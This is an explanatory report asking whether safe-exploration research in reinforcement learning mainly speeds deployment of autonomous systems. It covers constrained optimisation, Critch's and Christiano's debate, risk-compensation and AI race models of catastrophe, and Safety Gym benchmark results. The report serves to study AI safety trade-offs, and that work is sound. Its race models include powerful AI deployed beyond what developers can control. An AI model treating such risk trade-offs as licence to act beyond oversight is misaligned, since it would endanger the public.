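# Does Safe-Exploration Research Mainly Speed Up the Deployment of Autonomous Systems?

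## What safe exploration is, and what the charge against it says

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. Safe exploration is the part of RL research that tries to keep harmful actions rare or absent during that learning. Researchers have worked on it under that name since at least 2008, mostly for robots, vehicles and industrial machinery. Critics charge that the work mainly lets companies deploy autonomous systems sooner, and that total risk stays the same or rises.

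### Why a learner has to try things

Suppose a wheeled robot carries bins around a warehouse where people also walk. *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (Farrell, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that mobile robots have transformed warehouse logistics, but that the safety of the workers around them is still a critical challenge. Several times a second, the robot's controller receives a description of the situation, called the *state*, which includes the robot's position and speed, the shelves, and the people nearby. The controller then outputs an *action*, such as a speed and a direction. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*. After each action the controller receives a number, the *reward*, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. An engineer might give ten points for each delivered bin.

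Nobody tells the robot which actions are good. Suppose its current policy is to take the long way round the packing station, which earns a fair reward. The short way, past the packers, might earn more or might end in a collision, and the robot can't find out which by repeating the long way. RL therefore needs *exploration*, which means trying actions that look second best on current information but teach the learner something. The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action some small fraction of the time. A robot that makes ten decisions a second and picks randomly 5% of the time makes 1,800 random moves an hour, whether the aisle is empty or crowded. García and Fernández (2015) reviewed the field in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* and found most exploration methods "blind to the risk of actions".

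Learning by trial and error is harmless in a simulator, but a robot that learns this way on a warehouse floor finds out that clipping someone's heel is bad only after doing it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that cleverer exploration may even be worse than random movement, because a learner that follows one bad plan for a minute can get into more trouble than one that jerks left for a tenth of a second.

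Harm can also become unavoidable well before it shows. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) calls a step *fatal* if its reward falls below a set threshold, and a state *supercritical* if no policy can guarantee that a fatal step will never follow. The paper's test case is a simplified gas turbine. More fuel means more power and more reward, but above half fuel a damaging hum in the combustion chamber starts to reinforce itself. If the controller starts at half fuel with almost no hum and adds fuel one notch at a time, the reward is about 2.9 at 85% fuel, and cutting back still quiets the turbine in time. One more notch raises the reward to about 3.1, but then even if the controller cuts fuel at once and keeps cutting, the hum grows until the fourth step is fatal. Similarly, a robot driving fast towards a blind corner can run out of room to brake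 before it hits anything. States like these are one kind of *trap*, a state from which a learner cannot recover, whatever it does.

### Harm during learning and harm afterwards

Training-time risk is the chance that a system causes harm while it is still learning, rather than after release. García and Fernández's definition of the wider field, safe RL, covers both periods, and a robot can do well in one and badly in the other. A robot that runs into forty people in its first month and nobody after that has a good final policy but a terrible safety record in training. Another might harm no one during training and then hurt someone after release, because the customer's building has glass doors and the training hall had none.

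For this reason, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, recommended reporting three numbers: how well the final policy does its task, how well it stays within the safety limits, and the average rate of unsafe behaviour throughout training. A method that improves only the third number does not benefit people who encounter the finished product.

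Training and deployment are clearly separate only if learning stops at release. Much of the current work aims at systems that keep learning afterwards. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, want agents that keep learning and adapting outside controlled environments such as simulators. A robot like that would bring the risks of training to the customer's premises. This matters a good deal for the charge, because a technique that makes learning near people safe enough to attempt may also be why anyone attempts it.

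### The problem in one formula

Most researchers who want a precise statement use the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), an RL problem in which reward is as high as possible while expected cost stays below a set limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later amounts count for less. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many runs. For the warehouse robot, the reward $r$ is the points for delivered bins, and the cost $c$ could be how far the robot has pushed into a one-metre zone around the nearest person. A human has to choose the limit $d$, which is how much of that intrusion to allow in a run. A higher $d$ leads to faster deliveries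 but more near misses, while with $d$ near zero the robot may barely move when anyone is nearby.

Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a system close to this in *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance*. Their robot follows one person through a crowd, with separate costs for straying from that person, intruding on other pedestrians and nearing obstacles. The zone around each pedestrian widens when the system has predicted that pedestrian's path poorly.

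The designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for each intrusion, but the right penalty is hard to choose. Suppose the short way past the packers allows two extra deliveries an hour, worth 20 points in total, and causes five intrusions. With a penalty of one point per intrusion, the robot still gains 15 points an hour by going that way. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post announcing simulated test environments of the same name, gives a similar example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays for each collision. In the constrained version, the designer sets the acceptable rate of intrusions, and training raises the penalty for as long as the rate is above that limit. Once the penalty exceeds four points, the robot no longer gains by taking the short way.

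Two gaps in the formula matter for the rest of this report. First, it limits only an average, so a cap of one intrusion an hour would permit ninety-nine clean hours followed by an hour with a hundred intrusions, which is hardly what a warehouse manager means by safe. Ray and colleagues list stricter variants, such as a cap on the chance of a very bad run. Second, the formula applies to the policy that training should produce and does not limit costs during training. Wendl and colleagues close that gap by requiring the cost limit to hold in every training episode, while tolerating poor task performance until training ends.

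Meeting that stricter demand takes knowledge from a source other than trial and error. Hans and colleagues suggested using an existing plant's basic controller as a backup. Wendl and colleagues similarly use a cautious policy obtained from a simulator or old data. Their algorithm takes the cost so far in a run, adds a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the next action and then finishing under the cautious policy, and hands control to that policy if the total would reach $d$. They prove that this keeps every episode within the limit with high probability, under several assumptions, including that the cautious policy is safe. None of this helps if the designer wrote the wrong cost function. A robot penalised only for entering the zone around a person can still drop a bin on someone's foot. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the objection that constraints merely move the problem of specifying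 good behaviour elsewhere, but they answer that a rule like "do not strike a human" carries over from task to task better than a reward does.

### What the field has said it is for

Hans and colleagues all listed the industrial manufacturer Siemens as an affiliation. They wanted to use reinforcement learning to run industrial plants, and they asked how to keep a learner from damaging a real plant.

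Eight years later *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, brought the subject to a much wider audience. It listed safe exploration among five research problems about accidents, which it defined as harmful and unexpected results from a system built for some other purpose. Its example was an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with mopping strategies but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The paper acknowledged that developers could often avoid the problem by cruder means, such as a fixed rule that makes a learning helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground. Such rules work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all beforehand. Amodei and colleagues doubted that this would be true of a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation. They also recommended exploring in simulation as much as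 possible, but expected that some exploration would probably always have to happen in the real world. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, described all five problems as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems".

Over the next few years, researchers wrote more directly about real-world use. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) opened with the problem of deploying an RL agent on a physical system, such as a robot or the cooling unit of a data centre. In November 2019 Ray and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wrote that simulators had enabled most of RL's successes, but that some things, above all human behaviour, are very hard to simulate. They expected training to move from simulation into the real world, and therefore urged the field to treat safe exploration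 as a critical area. A month later, *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019), a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, also introduced the problem as one of training in the real world. Its examples were a robot driving into a ditch and an agent writing an embarrassing email to its user's boss.

The 2019 position was a forecast, and much of the case for urgency depends on it. Seven years later, Gong and colleagues' robot trained among simulated pedestrians before it encountered real ones. Wendl and colleagues still treat real-world RL as a future prospect, calling safety "key to unlocking RL in the physical world".

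Critics did not have to guess at a motive, because safe-exploration researchers have said all along that they want RL to operate in real places. Outsiders have read them that way too. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* presents the 2016 list, in its section *Social Impact*, as "five challenges to real-world deployment" of RL agents. Amodei and colleagues had introduced the same five as sources of accidents. Both descriptions fit, because preventing the accidents removes an obstacle to deployment. Amodei and colleagues also mention that a principled method would simplify design and reduce the work of writing special rules for each machine.

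Still, this evidence is weaker than it looks. Any explanation of why harm during real-world training matters has to mention real-world training. A paper's introduction also describes what the researchers hoped for, which may have little to do with who went on to use the method. Hans and colleagues tested theirs only on the simplified turbine and left the real plant for future work.

### Three claims inside the charge

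The charge bundles together three claims that can come apart:

1. The main users of the research are people fielding products.
2. Without the research, release would come later.
3. Total risk does not fall.

The claim about users is the easiest to check. Evidence that commercial robots run safe-exploration methods would support it, as would citations in companies' patents and engineering documents. Company names on papers are weaker evidence, as the turbine example shows. If the firms that field learning systems rely on simulators, fences and fixed rules instead, and most citations of the research come from other academics, the claim is doubtful.

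Timing is harder to establish because it concerns a counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the research. Suppose the warehouse company will not release its robot below a certain level of reliability, and a safe-exploration method gets the robot there in March instead of September. The research has then brought the release forward by six months. But perhaps the company would otherwise have put up a barrier and started in March anyway, or started in March with a worse robot and more injuries, in which case it used the research without releasing any earlier. Good evidence for the timing claim would be a release that stalled because there was no safe way to learn and went ahead once there was one. Evidence against it would include comparable products that reached the market at the same time without any such method, and signs that price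 or battery life was holding everyone up. The research could also delay a release by making tests stricter. OpenAI's post suggested that developers and governments might adopt measures of safe learning in tests and standards.

Total risk is the harm done in training plus the harm done in use, which depends on the rate of harm per hour and on *exposure*, the number of hours. If a fleet runs for a million hours a year and injures four people, then halving the injury rate while tripling the hours raises the number of injuries to six. To support the claim about risk, a critic would need cases where use grew faster than the harm rate fell, and some reason to think that the safety research caused the growth. Falling injury totals in a growing fleet would be evidence against the claim, but only with a fair idea of what the totals would otherwise have been, including injuries from whatever the robots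 replaced. The claim would also be trivially true if no one used the research, but the critics aren't complaining about wasted effort.

A defender can concede the point about timing and still call the work differential progress, which means developing risk-reducing technology sooner relative to risk-increasing technology. In the warehouse, that would mean working out how robots can learn without hurting anyone before robots that learn on the job become cheap and common. But if the same method makes those robots common, the protection may come no sooner than the risk it is meant to reduce.

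## The argument that reliability research only moves the release date

In 2020 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, scored ten areas of AI research out of ten on how much they help to prevent human extinction or anything comparably bad, a goal he calls *existential safety*. Research on robustness to changed conditions got 1, the joint lowest score. He wrote that progress in it would "mostly be used to help roll out more AI technologies" sooner.

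Safe exploration is not one of Critch's ten areas, so applying the argument to it is an inference. He was writing about systems whose surroundings change, for instance between testing and release, so the warehouse robot that hurts someone after release because its training hall had no glass doors has a robustness problem in his sense. Side-effect minimisation, another of his areas, is about as close to safe exploration as robustness is, and he gave it 4. It tries to stop a system from doing damage that its task doesn't require, including to people with no stake in the product. A turbine controller that learns without wrecking the turbine protects its owner, who would pay for that protection anyway, while a robot that learns without hitting passers-by protects people who may have no say in buying it. The first case looks more like robustness and the second more like side effects, so it isn't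 obvious which of the two marks he would have given safe exploration.

The marks also measure only how much a research area helps prevent extinction, so an area could save thousands of people from robots and still get a 1. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch objected to people who say that keeping self-driving cars from crashing is not really AI safety. He thought it plainly is, but that it is a different problem from preventing extinction. He added that someone who finds extinction risk ridiculous could read *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that included safe exploration in its list of problems, without ever having to think about that risk.

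Critch explained under his post that he only thought robustness research did little directly for humanity's long-term fate. He was not warning people off it for fear that it might bring powerful AI sooner. He rated it 4 out of 10 for what it teaches a researcher, and said he would oppose any attempt to censor it as a topic.

### From reliability to release date

The argument starts from the premise that companies have a commercial reason to pay for robustness themselves, because they can't sell a robot that fails whenever the lighting changes. Critch wrote that robustness had never been especially neglected in the history of automation, and he expected it to become even less neglected by 2030. He granted that reinforcement learning had lagged somewhat behind.

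The next premise is that a firm releases a product once its reliability reaches a certain level, and not before. The post didn't state this premise. Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, suggested in the comments that Critch might be assuming it, and Critch agreed that he more or less was.

If both premises hold, research from outside the firm gets the product to the required reliability sooner, so the firm releases it sooner. The product is then exactly as reliable at release as it would have been at the later date.

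Critch considered earlier release a loss because society needs the time. He made the same complaint about research on teaching machines what people prefer, which also got a 1, and about AI alignment in general, by which he meant getting an AI system to do what a particular person or institution wants. He wrote that progress in alignment leaves less time to agree international treaties on the use of AI. His second objection to robustness research, which doesn't depend on release dates, was that people in the field seldom think hard about society and so tend not to see the consequences of what they are helping to build.

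An illustration with invented numbers shows how the threshold works. Suppose a warehouse robot has ten times as many accidents per hour as its maker will accept at release, and ordinary engineering cuts the rate by 30% a year. Release comes after $t$ years, where

$$10\times 0.7^{\,t}=1,\qquad t=\frac{\ln 10}{\ln(1/0.7)}\approx 6.5.$$

If a university group publishes a method that halves the accident rate once, the starting rate drops from ten times the limit to five times, and release comes after 4.5 years, about two years sooner. The robot has the same accident rate on release day in both cases, so the research changes only the release date.

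The size of that shift depends on how fast everything else is improving, not on how strict the limit is. If ordinary engineering cuts the accident rate by only 10% a year, the same halving brings release forward by 6.6 years, compared with nine months at 60% a year. This is in tension with the first premise, because the harder firms are already working on reliability, the less any outside contribution can move the date. A firm might also respond to a free method by cutting its own safety research, in which case the date might hardly move. Strong commercial incentives therefore support the claim that outside research adds little, but weaken the claim that it speeds up deployment.

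The illustration also changes if accidents after release are counted. Suppose the limit is ten accidents a year across the fleet, the fleet stays the same size, and engineers keep cutting the rate by 30% a year. The early release causes about 14 extra accidents between year 4.5 and year 6.5. After that, the robots cause half as many accidents each year as they would have without the research, because the one-off halving persists. This prevents about 14 accidents over all the following years, so the totals eventually match, and customers get two more years of deliveries. If the maker stops improving the robot once it is on sale, the later reduction does not occur and nothing offsets the early accidents.

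Safe exploration mainly reduces harm before release, so the threshold argument doesn't fully apply to it. If a firm was already going to let its robots learn on a real floor, safe exploration will reduce the number of people they injure while learning, whatever happens to the release date. But a firm may also have a threshold for letting robots learn near people, and a method that helps a robot meet that threshold can add injuries that more time in a simulator would have avoided.

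### Christiano's reply

Christiano thought a different release rule was more plausible, in which firms consider several qualities together and might release a product when its reliability and speed add up to enough. Under that rule, better reliability research would make products more reliable and somewhat slower than they would have been. That is good if reliability is worth having, and he thought it might be, since developers often want their systems to behave in socially desirable ways and can't yet make them do so dependably.

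Suppose, again with invented numbers, that safety and performance each start at zero and grow by one unit a year, and that the firm releases the product when they total ten. Without outside research, it releases in year 5, with five units of each. If outside research adds two units of safety, the total reaches ten in year 4, with six units of safety and four of performance. The customer gets only one of the two added units, because the product is released a year earlier and misses a year of the firm's own safety growth.

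The split depends on two things, which a slightly more general version makes visible. Let safety grow by $a$ units a year and performance by $b$, and let the firm count one unit of safety as worth $w$ units of performance when it decides whether to release. The share of any extra safety that survives to release day is

$$\frac{b}{wa+b}.$$

With $a=b=w=1$, the share is one half, as above. If the firm gives safety nine times the weight ($w=9$), the share falls to one tenth, so two extra units of safety bring release forward by 1.8 years and leave the product 0.2 units safer. As $w$ grows without limit, the share falls to zero and the rule becomes Critch's threshold.

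Critch replied that reliability is "a strongly dominant factor" in decisions about deploying real technology, and that treating it as the only factor seemed about right to him. In effect, he and Christiano disagreed about the size of $w$, and neither offered a measurement of it. Christiano made a similar point about the post as a whole, saying that its less common views seemed to rest on different estimates of how large various risks are.

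Critch's assumption looks strongest where someone other than the seller sets the safety threshold, such as a regulator applying a fixed legal standard. It looks weaker where a warehouse operator is choosing between a careful robot and a quick one. The seller of the careful robot can lose the contract on speed, so a method that makes its next model safer at the same speed may well leave it with a safer model on the market. Under the formula, safety research also appears to do more good when performance is improving quickly, because $b$ is then large and a short change in the release date sacrifices little safety. This runs against the usual intuition that fast progress makes outside safety work pointless, but it holds only while firms trade safety against performance.

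### When safer products get more use

Neither release rule accounts for exposure. Critch, writing about another research area, calculated how much it can matter. Suppose people perform some AI-related operation a million times, each with a small chance of disaster. For even a 55% chance that no disaster happens, each operation has to be about 99.99994% safe. A risk too small for a firm to detect in testing can therefore matter a great deal once the product is widely used.

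Exposure fits into a short formula. Let $r$ be the accidents per hour that a safety technique reduces, $x$ the accidents per hour that it doesn't touch, and $Q$ the hours of use. Total harm is

$$H=(r+x)\,Q.$$

For the warehouse robot, $r$ might cover collisions with people, while $x$ covers dropped bins and battery fires. If $Q$ stayed put, any cut in $r$ would lower the harm. But a robot that hits fewer people is easier to sell, and managers will let it into more aisles. Let $e$ be the percentage rise in $Q$ for each 1% fall in $r$. A 1% fall in $r$ lowers harm per hour by $r/(r+x)$ per cent and raises the hours by $e$ per cent, so a small improvement lowers total harm only if

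$$e<\frac{r}{r+x}.$$

If the technique deals with everything that can go wrong, $x$ is zero and the condition is that $e$ is below 1. If $e$ also stays constant over larger improvements, halving $r$ multiplies total harm by $2^{\,e-1}$. Total harm then falls by 29% if $e=0.5$ and rises by 41% if $e=1.5$. In the fleet from the previous section, hours tripled when the injury rate halved, so $e$ was about 1.6.

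The condition is stricter when the technique prevents only some kinds of accident. Suppose collisions make up half of all accidents, $e$ is again 0.5, and buyers respond to a halving of collisions as if all accidents had halved. Accidents per hour fall by only a quarter, while operating hours still rise by 41%, so total harm rises by 6%, compared with a 29% fall in the first case. A safe-exploration method that prevents one kind of accident therefore reduces total harm by less than its accident figures suggest if buyers treat it as a sign that the whole machine is safe.

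In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch said that extinction would most likely come from harms that many AI systems and their owners impose on one another and on everyone else. He did not expect commercial incentives to prevent these harms. In the formula's terms, he thinks $x$ is large. That makes his low rating of robustness research easier to understand, since lowering a small $r$ can do little about a large $x$, and any growth in use multiplies $x$.

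The formula still leaves out the accidents caused by whatever the robots replace. If the forklifts and tired drivers they displace cause $h$ accidents an hour, using the robots changes the total number of accidents by $(r+x-h)Q$. When $h$ is larger than $r+x$, more use means fewer accidents overall, so a high $e$ counts in the technique's favour.

Nobody can read off $e$ from theory. Economists have tried to measure responses of this kind for cars, most famously in Sam Peltzman's 1975 work on drivers. There are, however, some general arguments about when the response will be strong. Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, studied the simplest possible case, with one developer and no competitors. The developer chooses $C$, which stands for how capable its system is and how widely people use it. Safety work, $S$, has already been done by others. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe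 is $\exp(-C/S)$, and the developer maximises

$$\exp(-C/S)\,(C+k),$$

where $k$ is how much better life without the technology is than the catastrophe. The best choice turns out to be $C=S-k$, or zero if $S$ is smaller than $k$.

When $k=1$, a developer with one unit of safety work builds nothing, and the risk is zero. With two units, it sets capability $C$ to 1, and the chance of catastrophe is 39%. With four units, it sets $C$ to 3, and the chance is 53%. Doubling the safety work from two units to four halves the danger of each extra bit of capability, but the developer responds by tripling capability. Trammell calls a positive $k$ the more typical case, because people at an AI company presumably think that life without AI is better than a disaster. If they thought the two equally bad, $k$ would be zero, and the risk would stay at 63% however much safety work was done.

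The result depends heavily on the assumption, which Trammell himself considers unrealistic, that a larger $C$ always brings more benefit. If increasing $C$ beyond 3 brings no benefit, the developer has no reason to expand further once safety work passes four units. Risk rises with safety work up to that point and then falls, to 26% at ten units and about 10% at thirty. Trammell gives the example of flight. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly lowered the chance of a crash per flight, and passengers had little to gain from flying recklessly.

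A warehouse has only so many bins to move, so $e$ is probably high while robots are rare and low once they fill the building. The argument against safe exploration would then be most plausible early in a product's life, when a method opens a market that was closed, and less plausible later. The argument also depends on timing, because in Trammell's model the developer sees the safety work before choosing how far to go. Safety work that arrives after the developer has fixed its plans simply lowers the risk.

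### When developers race one another

Competition changes the calculation, because a developer that waits may lose to one that doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a widely used model of this, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the *enmity* between teams.

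The teams settle at a point where none gains by changing its safety level alone. If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster with $n$ teams is

$$1-\frac{\mu}{\eta n}\qquad\text{for }\mu<\eta n,$$

and zero for larger $\mu$. More teams and more enmity both make things worse. Information generally does too: the version in which teams know nothing is always the safest of the three that Armstrong and colleagues worked out.

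The model has no separate term for better safety technology, but $\mu$ comes close. When it is high, skill determines who wins the race, and a team gains little by skimping on precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets a higher $\mu$ to mean that firms give up a smaller proportion of their score to reach a given level of safety. This fairly describes the benefit of a safety technique that sacrifices little performance. On that interpretation, better safety technology always helps. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, raising $\mu$ from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to 20% if the teams have no information, and from 67% to 49% if they have full information.

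Armstrong and colleagues thought the technology mostly determines $\mu$, so they doubted that anyone could do much about it. Their best suggestion was to steer research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. One such approach would be a learning method that reaches good performance about as fast without dangerous trials as with them.

This result is more favourable to safety research than the charge suggests, but the model can hardly produce any other. Some team always finishes the race and launches, and no team can hold off because of the danger, so safety research never causes a launch that would not otherwise have happened. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, makes the related criticism that the model leaves out the incentives behind the players'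 decisions to invest. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines one such decision, the purchase of inputs such as computing power, and finds that cheaper inputs can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on whether safety or performance grows faster as developers buy more. Something similar could apply to safe exploration, since a method that prevents robots from breaking also saves money, which the firm can spend on either safety or performance.

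#### A race in which the players can wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets the competitors wait, which changes the answer. The players are two rival states racing to deploy a powerful technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up a level each round. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, a weaker version that it understands better, or nothing. Deploying the powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt both sides. A state that reaches level 3 can deploy the technology without risk, which is the reason to wait. A disaster lowers each side's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by a number below 1, called its enmity.

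Suppose researchers make the most powerful version safer. If both states behave as before, the total risk falls. But a state that was only just holding back may now decide to deploy. In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3, one state starts a level ahead, and the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state at level 2 deploys it. With those settings, the model gives the following totals.

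| Risk each time a state deploys the most powerful version it can | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Above about 20% | Both wait while one is ahead, and deploy the weaker version if the other catches up | About 4% |
| About 17% to 20% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits, but both deploy the most powerful version if tied | About 9% to 10% |
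| Just below 17% | Both always deploy the most powerful version they can | About 18% |

Lowering the risk per deployment from 21% to 16% therefore raises the chance of a disaster from about 4% to about 17%. The risk per deployment has to fall below 9% before the chance of a disaster is back under its level in the middle row. Even at 5%, the lowest risk per deployment possible in this example, the chance of a disaster is about 5%, still above the 4% in the top row. These are the best cases, because where several outcomes were stable, Stafford and colleagues always used the one with the least risk.

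Safety improvements can raise the total risk only when fear of an accident is keeping somebody from deploying. If both states are already deploying the most powerful version they can at every stage, each further improvement lowers the total risk. Safety research is therefore more likely to help when enmity is high, because bitter rivals are already reckless and have less caution left to lose. Lower enmity still makes the race safer overall, but it means safety researchers need a larger improvement before their work reduces the risk.

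Stafford and colleagues therefore suggested that researchers sometimes wait to share a safety result until it is good enough to reduce the risk substantially, or first make a less powerful version safe so that states choose it over the dangerous one. Their example was fully autonomous weapons, which major powers had so far refrained from fielding for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial safety improvement might persuade them to field these weapons while much of the danger remained. An AI company that holds back a strong model because it can't control it is in a similar position.

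A model of rival great powers may not apply to warehouse robots, because a robot accident hurts a few people at one site and the maker's competitors carry on. Stafford and colleagues did check a version in which the harm falls mainly on whoever deploys, and found that safety improvements could still backfire. But in the warehouse case, the reward for being first is too small to make a firm accept large risks to itself. Fewer firms will therefore be in a position where a modest safety improvement would persuade them to release a dangerous product.

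The competitor that is behind also matters in the model. It gives up if it has no real chance, but if it is hostile and fairly capable, it will gamble on technology it doesn't understand. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for this. It had people play a two-player race in which they chose between safe and unsafe development, and found that falling behind pushed them toward unsafe development. A safety method might therefore do more good at a firm that is falling behind, and would have taken the risk anyway, than at a cautious leader.

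#### Faster safety progress and lower danger are different things

Models from late 2026 suggest that "better safety technology" covers two quantities that can push firms in opposite directions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop at any speed from zero to a maximum. A safety threshold, the capability that current safety knowledge can handle, rises at a constant rate below that maximum. There is no danger while both firms stay at or under the threshold. When the more advanced firm goes above it, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Firms can race, or they can *pace*, which in the simplest case means advancing together along the threshold.

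Fudenberg and Koh proved that a faster-rising threshold favours pacing and that a lower disaster risk above the threshold favours racing. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that racing side by side makes both firms' profits grow by 10 percentage points a year, and that the threshold rises at half the maximum speed. Pacing then reduces each firm's growth by five points. If racing carries a 6% yearly risk of disaster, both firms do better by pacing, which carries no risk. If research cuts the risk of racing to 4%, both do better by racing, so the actual risk rises from zero to 4% a year. But if the research instead makes the threshold rise at 80% of the maximum speed, pacing reduces growth by only two points and remains the better choice even when racing carries a 4% risk.

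Safe-exploration methods could do either. A method that proves a robot safe in more situations resembles a rising threshold, while one that makes its mistakes less harmful but leaves it in situations nobody understands resembles a lower risk above the threshold. On this reasoning, the second kind is more likely to encourage haste, though neither kind guarantees a particular outcome. Fudenberg and Koh also found that at moderate levels of risk both racing and pacing can be stable, so two firms may race even though both would gain from restraint. This can happen even when the threshold rises almost as fast as the firms can develop.

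*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race between three AI companies. Each company divides its computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research. Safety knowledge builds up over time and lowers the danger of every later system. The starting figures come from a scenario and are not estimates of real risk. At full speed, with half of all computing power going to capability and 5% to safety, the companies pass through the dangerous period in 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

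Requiring every company to put 25% into safety lowers the chance of catastrophe to 53.6%, so more safety research reduces total risk in this model even though the companies are still racing. A common rule on capability research reduces the risk far more. If all three companies adopt the share that would be best for them jointly, the period stretches to 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 4.1%. Unlike Critch's firms, the companies in this model don't wait for a fixed level of reliability. Each weighs a better chance of winning the commercial prize against the danger its own speed adds, and it bears only part of that danger.

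The gap between 53.6% and 4.1% gives some support to Critch's concern about time, since a safety method that shortened the period could easily add more danger than it removed. But in Gan's model, that concern depends on the companies learning from safety research. Delay gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new level of capability, and it also means people spend longer living with systems that are already dangerous. In the main scenario, the first effect is much larger. If safety research taught the companies nothing, only the second would remain, and each month of delay would add to the danger or at best leave it unchanged.

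## Laboratory experiments: what the methods prevent and what they cost

In the models of release and racing, a safety method only lowers the accident rate. In the laboratory, it usually also changes how well the robot works. Suppose a method halves the warehouse robot's collisions but cuts its deliveries by a third. The developer has given up performance for safety, and some customers would rather keep the old robot. If collisions instead stay the same and deliveries rise by a third, the method has added to capability as directly as a faster motor would. Readers can distinguish these outcomes if an experiment reports both accidents and performance.

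Most safe-exploration methods take one of four approaches: they adjust a penalty during training, put a check between the learner and the machine, let the learner spread outwards from a small safe region, or begin with a cautious policy that already works.

### Penalties adjusted during training

The adjustable penalty for intrusions described earlier is an example of a *Lagrangian method*. Training improves the policy under the current penalty, $\lambda$, and then changes the penalty according to how far the latest runs missed the limit:

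$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_c-d)\big)$$

Here $\hat J_c$ is the average cost per run in the latest batch, $d$ is the limit, and $\eta$ sets how fast the penalty changes. With a limit of 25 and $\eta=0.01$, a batch that averages 60 raises the penalty by 0.35, and one that averages 15 lowers it by 0.1.

*Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO) calculates a new penalty at every update instead of adjusting the old one. It allows only small changes to the policy and picks the one that should earn the most reward while keeping the predicted cost under the limit.

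Both methods need a signal that marks unsafe events and a human to choose the limit. They are easy to apply because they need no knowledge of the robot or the building, but without that knowledge they can't prevent the robot's first collision. According to Ray and colleagues, standard algorithms that neither store old experience nor model the world "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them".

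Ray and colleagues tested both methods in Safety Gym, their set of simulated obstacle courses. The robots were a simple one called Point, a small car, and a four-legged machine called Doggo. Each had to reach a series of spots, press buttons or push a box. The clutter in the way came in two densities, and the simulator rearranged it for every run. A run lasted 1,000 steps, each step with an unsafe event counted as one point, and the limit was an average of 25 points a run. Point and the car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. For comparison, the researchers also trained robots with two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, which received no information about these points. The averages over all 18 courses, with PPO's result set to 1, were as follows.

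| Algorithm | Reward of the final policy | Final policy's cost above the limit | Rate of unsafe steps over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian version of PPO removed 97% of the excess cost but lost 76% of the reward. Unsafe steps during training fell by about as much as the reward did, although the limit allowed some of those that remained. CPO kept most of the reward but left most of the excess cost, which Ray and colleagues attributed to errors in its approximations. OpenAI said the Lagrangian methods outperformed CPO, overturning an earlier result.

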